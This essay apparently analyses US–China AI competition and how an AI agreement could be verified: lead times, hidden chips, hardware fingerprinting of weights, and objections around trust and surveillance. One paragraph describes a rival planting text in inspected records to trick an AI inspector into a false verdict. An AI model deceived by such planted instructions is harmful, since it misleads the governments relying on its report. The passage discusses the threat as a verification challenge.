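The Institute for Progress recommends extending the American lead to gain time and leverage. It estimates the United States is about eight months ahead of China in capabilities and has about ten times as much computing power, a larger ratio than the estimates given earlier imply. It cites an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from copying American models could add seven months to the lead. It thinks that also tightening export controls could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case.

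If American developers slowed to half speed while Chinese ones continued at full speed, an eight-month lead would last 16 months. For its lead to last through three years of work on verification, the United States would need to start 18 months ahead. A longer lead could therefore provide enough time, if the government used it to slow down and build the tools.

China would have little reason to expect that. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would look the same to Beijing whether Washington wanted time to negotiate or wanted to win. They might make China build its own chip industry faster and more secretly, which would make a later deal harder to verify. The institute would pair the controls with talks on risk guidelines and verification methods, but a promise to slow down once the American lead reached a stated size would be more convincing. Trump has said he wants to keep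 the lead, so such a promise seems unlikely.

AI progress will help both inspectors and cheaters. The institute suggests that a trusted AI system could examine a rival's secret records, report only whether there was a violation, and then have its memory wiped. This could solve much of the problem of inspections being used for spying. But the rival might plant text in the records that tricks the AI into giving the wrong answer, and the institute expects a constant contest between such tricks and defences against them.

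As training becomes more efficient, a state can cheat with fewer chips. By the earlier arithmetic, it would need about 13,000 hidden H100s to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations within 32 weeks. If efficiency triples every year, it would need about 480 to get the same result in three years. The institute says efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year, counting improvements in data and in how developers refine and use models. At that rate, the state would need only 13. A small secret project probably couldn't capture all those gains, but a verification system that takes three years to build and is designed to catch today's violations could miss the ones that matter by then.

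Redesigning AI chips may therefore take too long. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* argues that if timelines are short, engineers should change the circuit board or the built-in software instead. One idea is to add a small processor that fingerprints the weights sent to the chip. A huge number of different fingerprints would suggest training, which changes the weights, while a few thousand would suggest ordinary use.

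### Objections to building first

China may not trust tools that Americans designed. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that US government involvement could reduce foreign confidence, and says other governments should ideally take part or at least see the work. But it thinks speed probably matters more than international support. This is risky, because a tool that China rejects would not make a deal more likely.

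Designs that each side can build for itself would reduce this risk. Cankaya has proposed a system that doesn't need chips trusted by both governments. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so Chinese engineers could afford to build and attack their own. Shih and colleagues also want research that both countries trust. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union gained more confidence from taking measurements at each other's sites than from reading each other's test results.

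The tools could also be used for surveillance. Equipment that shows where a chip is and what it runs could help a government watch companies, political opponents or foreign customers. The institute recommends a registry of American chips partly to prevent smuggling, and says the registry would support both verification and intelligence collection. China is unlikely to ignore the intelligence use. Designers can limit the information that leaves a data centre to a few agreed facts, but a government that controls the equipment could later demand more.

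Honest research can also weaken support for a deal. In 1959, new seismic data and the theory of muffled explosions made a test ban look much harder to verify than it had a year earlier, though some of the alarming estimates were wrong. Lucid's attackers may find flaws that opponents of an AI deal could cite for years. It is still better to find a real flaw before relying on the system, and publishing the methods would let other researchers catch a mistaken result.

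Research can also substitute for a decision. After 1963 the United States spent heavily on better detection while it continued testing underground, and the Group of Scientific Experts kept working through years when there were no negotiations on a complete ban. AI companies could similarly pay for verification research, point to it as proof of responsibility, and keep racing. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to draw up thresholds that would trigger a response, but does not ask the government or companies to commit to acting on them.

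Engineers building verification tools still need some decisions from governments. Amodo says some tools can check several rules while others suit only one, and it has asked governments and companies which claims matter most. If they don't answer, engineers could spend years perfecting a way to prove that chips aren't training models, and negotiators could then choose to limit automated research instead.
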